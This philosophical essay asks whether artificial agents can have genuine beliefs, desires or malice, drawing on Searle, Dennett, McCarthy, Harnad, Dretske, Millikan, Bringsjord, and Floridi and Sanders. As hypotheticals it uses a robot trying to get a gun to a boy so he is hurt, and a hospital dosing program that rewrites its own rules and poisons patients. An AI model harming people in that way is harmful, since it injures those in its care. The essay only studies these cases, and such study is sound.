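Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, distinguishes three ways of talking about thirst:

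- "I am thirsty" describes a real desire to drink, which has original intentionality. Searle calls it "intrinsic".
- A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality.
- "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. The lawn behaves *as if* it wanted water. Searle stresses that as-if intentionality isn't a kind of intentionality at all.

On this view, the formula about harming the boy is like the French sentence, because programmers gave it a meaning. The robot that reaches for the gun is like the lawn. A single machine can therefore contain symbols with derived intentionality and also behave as if it had intentions of its own.

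Searle thinks that anyone who denies the difference between real and as-if intentionality has to find minds everywhere, even in a falling stone, which behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" with a "decision making ability", and asks whether anyone thinks there is no difference in principle between the "gut brain" and the brain.

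The stone is a poor comparison for the robot, though, because a stone that lands on a roof stays there, while the robot looks for another route if someone locks the door. Attributing a desire to the robot helps us predict what it will do next, but gravity is enough to predict what the stone will do. Searle could accept this and still call the robot's desire a useful fiction.

### Does the whole room understand?

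According to the *systems reply*, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the system as a whole understands Chinese, even if the man in the room does not. He is only one part of the system, which also includes the rulebook, the paper and the stock of symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and Searle concludes that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does. But this doesn't follow, because parts often have properties that the whole lacks, just as a heavy piano has light keys.

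Searle has two further answers. First, even if the man did contain a Chinese subsystem, it would be nothing like his English one. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Second, the man's stomach also takes something in, processes it and puts something out, so by the same reasoning it would have to understand things too. A defender of the systems reply can answer that nobody could hold a conversation with a stomach. Searle's more important complaint about the reply, that its defenders just assume the system understands, is fair. The systems reply exposes a gap in his argument, but it isn't a reason to believe that the character understands what a gun is.

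### Putting the room inside a robot

The *robot reply*, from Yale, is to connect the program to a camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares it to causal theories of reference, in which a word refers to something because of the causal connection between them.

Searle first notes that this reply gives up the claim that thinking is only manipulating symbols. He then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he hands back move its arms, but he doesn't know this. In the case of the robot with the gun, he might match a few shapes, pass out a slip of paper, and go back to his rulebook while the arm gives the boy the gun, which would horrify him if he found out.

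This shows that the man doesn't intend the harm. But a murderer's brain cells don't intend anything either, and we don't conclude that the murderer had no intent. So Searle's answer faces the same difficulty as his answer to the systems reply, and the case that the system intends the harm is now stronger because its symbols change with what happens to the boy.

Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like a human being, we could not resist attributing intentionality to it. He thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We attribute mental states to dogs, he says, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. Only the first reason could apply to the robot.

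The Chinese room is also about understanding language, which a malicious agent may not need to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* raises the possibility of a robot that has a dog's level of consciousness, beliefs and desires without understanding any natural language. A dog can want to bite someone without understanding language. If such a robot lacks beliefs and desires, its failure to understand Chinese can't be the reason.

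### Useful beliefs

Searle was also annoyed by McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, such as the belief that the room is too cold. Searle challenges his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He thinks a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is false.

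McCarthy argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or an intention to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribes these qualities one at a time, so ascribing a belief to a thermostat doesn't require ascribing other mental qualities to it.

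Even someone with the robot's complete code could have good reasons to ascribe beliefs to it. She may not be able to observe its current state directly, and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow. If the robot keeps searching an empty drawer, she can guess that it falsely believes the gun is there, and then look for the faulty formula.

McCarthy also proposes that a machine's output is a *deliberate action* if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Applying this test requires a theory of the machine in which the intention can be changed while everything else stays the same. McCarthy compares this to two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. They can settle the question because they share a theory of skiing, even though they can't observe what would have happened if the pupil had bent his knees.

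Both agents pass McCarthy's test, since without its intention the robot would leave the gun alone and the character would print a different answer. McCarthy thought that programmers could probably make computers exhibit love and hate, though he didn't think intelligent behaviour required either. But his test shows when the word "intention" is informative, and was never meant to detect original intentionality.

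Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether someone has a belief is a matter of fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it depends partly on interpretation, like whether they have style or talent. Dennett tries to combine the two. According to an abstract of his reproduced in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*, anything is an intentional system, "whatever its innards", if one can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them.

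Dennett thinks such systems are more than an observer's interpretation. He imagines a Martian who predicts human behaviour by tracking every particle. The Martian would find it almost miraculous that an Earthling who overhears a telephone call can predict that a man will shortly come home with a bottle of wine. In a passage from the essay quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett explains that talk of beliefs and desires captures patterns that persist through many kinds of physical disturbance. The robot's behaviour has such a pattern, because the robot will try to get the gun to the boy by any available route. The character's behaviour has much less of one, because the character can only print sentences.

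### Are people's intentions derived too?

Dennett also rejects the idea that human beings have original intentionality and artefacts have only the derived kind. He describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. The state that meant "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and a quarter now counts as a fake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Most philosophers would agree that the machine's states mean whatever its users need them to mean.

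Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen inside a giant robot that must keep you alive until 2401. It has to find energy, avoid danger, and make deals with other robots without your help. It may even adopt projects that you would hate. If its intentionality is still only derived, because you built it for your own purposes, then ours seems to be derived too. Natural selection, in effect, built our bodies to preserve our genes.

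One could object that our wants can't come from our genes, because genes don't want anything. Dennett accepts that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks it can still favour a design for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for the sound they make. If that is enough for a purpose, people and robots both get their purposes from the processes that produced them, though those processes differ.

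This argument weakens the objection that the robot's malice is "only" derived, but it doesn't show that the robot has any malice. Its behaviour must still form a rich enough pattern to count as malicious, and a few days of chasing one boy with one gun is not a very rich pattern.

### The part that a formula plays

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. On this view, a desire that the boy be hurt is a state that combines with beliefs to produce attempts to hurt him, and goes away once he is hurt.

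If a symbol's meaning depends only on its role inside the program, the problem of the gun and the sandwich affects the character and the robot equally. If that role also includes causes and effects in the world, the robot's symbols have a much stronger claim to meaning. Bleeding causes `G3(boy)`, and the wish for `G3(boy)` causes bleeding, which rules out the sandwich interpretation.

A symbol's role can also be too limited to justify the word we use to translate it. People who want to hurt a boy usually know that injuries are painful, that he would mind, and that his parents would try to stop them. If the robot has no formulas that connect `G3` with pain or with the boy's wishes, then `G3` is closer in meaning to "bleeding" than to "harm". Its designer could add those formulas, so under functionalism, malice depends partly on how much the robot knows about its victim.

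Philosophers have recently returned to these questions because of language models. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that, on several leading theories of belief and desire, some existing *language agents* have both. Language agents are programs that store observations, goals and plans as English sentences and use a language model to decide what to do based on them. This is close to a belief-desire-intention design, with sentences in place of formulas. If a stored sentence can be a desire because of how it guides an agent, a stored formula probably can too. The robot is at a disadvantage, though, because it can use only what follows from its stored formulas, while a language model can draw on a vast number of associations with the word "hurt".

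In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers asks researchers to work on "thought logging", which means recording what an AI system believes and desires over time. This is very hard for a neural network. A logic-based agent already has something close to such a log, but the entries look like `G1(E, G3(boy))`, and we still need a theory of content to translate them.

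### Blood or ketchup

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took Searle's argument seriously and asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) what the symbols were missing. He compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

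Harnad's solution is to *ground* some basic symbols in the ability to recognise what they stand for. Other symbols can then be built from these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes, will recognise the first zebra she sees. Harnad regards grounding as necessary for meaning, but doesn't claim it is sufficient.

The character's symbols are defined only by other symbols, as in a dictionary. Moving it to Second Life, where Eddie lived, might not help much, because the virtual world's software can supply an object already labelled `gun`. The robot can ground `boy` and `Gun` if it recognises boys and guns through its camera. Grounding `Wrong`, which Bringsjord's definition of evil also requires, would be much harder.

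Searle would object that the camera only sends more symbols into the room. Harnad answers that seeing isn't symbol manipulation. If the man in the room had to do the robot's seeing for it, he would have to look at the boy. This answer works best for a robot whose vision is thoroughly mixed with its thinking. In many logic-based robots, separate software processes the image and passes the resulting symbol to the planner, which is close to what Searle describes.

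It is also unclear what the robot recognises. Suppose its vision software adds `G3(boy)` whenever there is something red on the boy's skin, and one day he spills ketchup on his arm. Either the robot now falsely believes that he is hurt, or it correctly believes that he has something red on him. If `G3(boy)` means only that he has something red on him, the robot never wanted to hurt him, and putting ketchup on him would have achieved its goal as well as shooting him.

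To decide whether the robot has made a mistake, we need to know what the token is *supposed* to indicate. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both look for the answer in its history.

For Dretske, a doorbell is supposed to indicate that someone is at the door, though a short circuit can make it ring when no one is there. But people assigned it this function. A state acquires a function of its own when a creature learns to use it to guide action because of what it indicates. If the robot's designer connected red patches to `G3`, the token has only an assigned meaning. If the robot learned from experience which sights go with injuries, and now relies on them for that reason, the token could be about injury without anyone assigning it that meaning. Dretske thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality in this way but could not be created with it.

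Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned. Nothing counts as a mistake until the learning is over, and there is no clear point at which it ends. Another problem is that even if our robot learned to recognise injuries, its wish for them didn't come from learning, because the designer typed it in.

Millikan starts from biological functions. A heart is supposed to pump blood, even if it fails, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, since the signal from its eye exists because it led earlier frogs to food. Artefacts also have real functions, which they can derive from their makers' purposes. On this account, `G3` has the function of tracking injury if the designer put it there for that purpose, and it is a mistake when ketchup triggers it.

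Theories that base a symbol's content on its history have an odd consequence. If someone copied the learned parts of one robot into a new machine, both would chase the boy in exactly the same way. But if content requires a history of learning, the old robot's symbols might be about wounds and the new one's about nothing.

### Does the agent have to be conscious?

Searle's thirsty man feels thirsty, but none of the accounts so far requires the robot to feel anything. Some philosophers think the robot can't have real intentions unless it feels something. But people have many beliefs and intentions they aren't conscious of. A man who intends to poison his rival on Friday still intends to do it while he is asleep on Thursday.

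Searle's solution is that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel reconstructs his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. We always think about things under some aspect. A man can want water without wanting H2O, if he knows no chemistry.
2. Facts about his behaviour and his neurons, described from outside, don't settle which aspect he has in mind.
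3. When the desire is conscious, how things seem to him settles it.
4. So an unconscious desire has an aspect only if it could become conscious.

A logic-based agent can store `Water` and `H2O` as separate names and prevent one from replacing the other inside a belief, as ShadowProver does with Hesperus and Phosphorus. This copies the logical side of line 1. Searle would say that two labels aren't two ways of thinking about something. But the step to line 4 is weak, because it assumes that only consciousness could make a label a way of thinking about something. Kriegel concludes only that the idea that intentionality depends on consciousness deserves more serious consideration than it has received, and that some versions of it are compatible with a scientific view of the mind.

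In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) calls Searle's view of consciousness "highly idiosyncratic". Dennett would reverse Searle's order of explanation, starting with intentionality and treating consciousness as something that develops from it.

| Account | What an agent needs | The character | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Causal powers equal to the brain's | No | No |
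| McCarthy | A mental description that is as informative as it would be for a person | Yes, for a few beliefs and wishes | Yes |
| Dennett | Behaviour that one can predict from beliefs and desires | Barely | Yes, within a narrow range |
| Functional role | A state with the right causes and effects | Only if roles inside the program are enough | Roughly, though "harm" may be too rich a word |
| Harnad | Symbols grounded in recognition | No | Partly; this may be necessary but not sufficient |
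| Dretske | A state that the agent learned to use because of what it indicates | No | Only for what it has learned |
| Millikan | A function that comes from selection or design | Yes, derived from its designers | Yes, derived from its designers |
| Consciousness required | Experience, or states that could become conscious | No, unless it is conscious | No, unless it is conscious |

Both agents have the same formulas, so the differences between the last two columns come entirely from the camera, the arm and what the robot has learned. As long as E can only answer questions, refining its formulas about harm would do little to make its malice more real.

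### Bringsjord's zombies

In March 2008 Bringsjord seemed to give two different answers to whether his characters had minds. In the abstract of their conference paper on Eddie, he and his colleagues complain that existing virtual characters offer only an illusion of mentality. They say the designers of these characters, like behaviourists, consider inputs and outputs and ignore the structures in between. Convincing characters, they write, "must possess genuine mental states". In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's announcement, Bringsjord adds that such characters have to "believe things, want things, remember things".

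On the last day of the same month, Melito (2008) published part of an interview with Bringsjord in *Dumb Humans and Ruthless Machines (Part 3)*. "Any AI at all is a form of a zombie," Bringsjord says, meaning that it has no consciousness or emotion. At best, he says, it can convince people that it is human, which sounds much like the illusion that he and his colleagues had complained about.

Bringsjord had doubted that machines could have minds since at least 1987, when he titled his doctoral thesis *The Failure of Computationalism*. Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computing. In *What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1992), he argued that robots would do more and more of what people do but would never be persons. According to a biography in Aarhus University's *Abstract Christioph Bartneck*, he claims to have deduced by reasoning alone that the human mind will always be superior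 to such machines.

The two statements could be compatible if "genuine mental states" is read modestly. In a 2008 version of the announcement, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute quotes Bringsjord as saying that his avatars have "states that are correlates to those experienced by humans". A correlate of a belief might not be a belief. On this reading, "genuine" only distinguishes Eddie, who derives where John will look for the bear, from a character with canned replies. Zombies can certainly have stored formulas, so they could have mental states in this sense. But then "genuine" is misleading, since someone with Searle's views would call a correlate a simulation.

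Bringsjord may instead think that emotions require consciousness but beliefs and desires don't. A zombie could then really believe that the bear is in Box B and feel nothing about it. He could hold this view and still reject computationalism, because someone can deny that the *whole* mind is computation while accepting that beliefs are. This reading also fits his later work better. He and Clark call the lying machine a genuine sophist, and his team separates an "intellectual" form of akrasia from the kind that people feel. But he would then have to explain how Eddie's formulas come to be about bears, which is the question Searle raises.

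A less charitable explanation is that he spoke loosely to reporters or that the abstract oversold the work. The published remarks don't rule out either possibility.

It is hard for E to be evil on any of these readings. Bringsjord's definition applies to persons, so if no robot can be a person, E is excluded whatever its formulas are. The definition also requires hope. A zombie cannot hope if hope is an emotion. It could if hope is just a desire together with a belief, but hope without feeling would be strange. Bringsjord's other views therefore make it very hard to defend his suggestion, from around 2009, that E and Arnie might themselves be evil.

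### Evil without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders avoid the problem of meaning by denying that evil requires a mind. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), they propose adding *artificial evil*, the harm that autonomous programs do, to the traditional categories of moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they set out conditions for being an agent that don't mention beliefs or intentions:

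- It is *interactive*, so it and its environment affect each other.
- It is *autonomous*, so it can change its state without an outside cause.
- It is *adaptable*, so experience can change the rules by which it changes its state.

Floridi and Sanders count any agent that can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent, a view they call "mind-less morality". They distinguish being *accountable* for a harm, which requires only being its source, from being *responsible* for it in a way that deserves blame. People can deal with an accountable program by modifying, isolating or deleting it.

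The character fails the third condition because nothing that happens to it changes its rules. The robot passes only if it learns. Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer takes into account. A program that seems to adapt when we watch it play a game may turn out to follow a fixed rule when we read its code. Oddly, this means a robot could be a moral agent to the boy's parents but not to its programmer.

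Kenneth Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009) defends the standard view that a moral agent can choose its actions freely and understands the difference between right and wrong. Himma argues that each of these abilities requires consciousness, so an artificial moral agent is possible only if an artificial conscious being is possible. Johnson would also reject the idea that a program can be a moral agent by itself.

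Much of this dispute is about what to call things. Suppose a program that sets drug doses in a hospital gradually changes its own rules and starts to poison patients. Floridi and Sanders give a reason to treat the program as the source of the harm and respond without first settling whether it is conscious, which is especially useful if no person was careless. Himma can agree that the hospital should switch the program off, just as it would throw away contaminated medicine, and still deny that the program has done anything evil.

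Himma's side is better suited to the question of malice, because a theory that leaves out intentions can't be used to decide whether an agent has a malicious one. By Floridi and Sanders's standard, the hospital program could be a source of artificial evil without containing any formula about the patients' deaths. Even Claudia Card, who doesn't require any particular motive, counts a harm as evil only if it results from culpable wrongdoing, and it is hard to see how a program could be culpable if it understood nothing.
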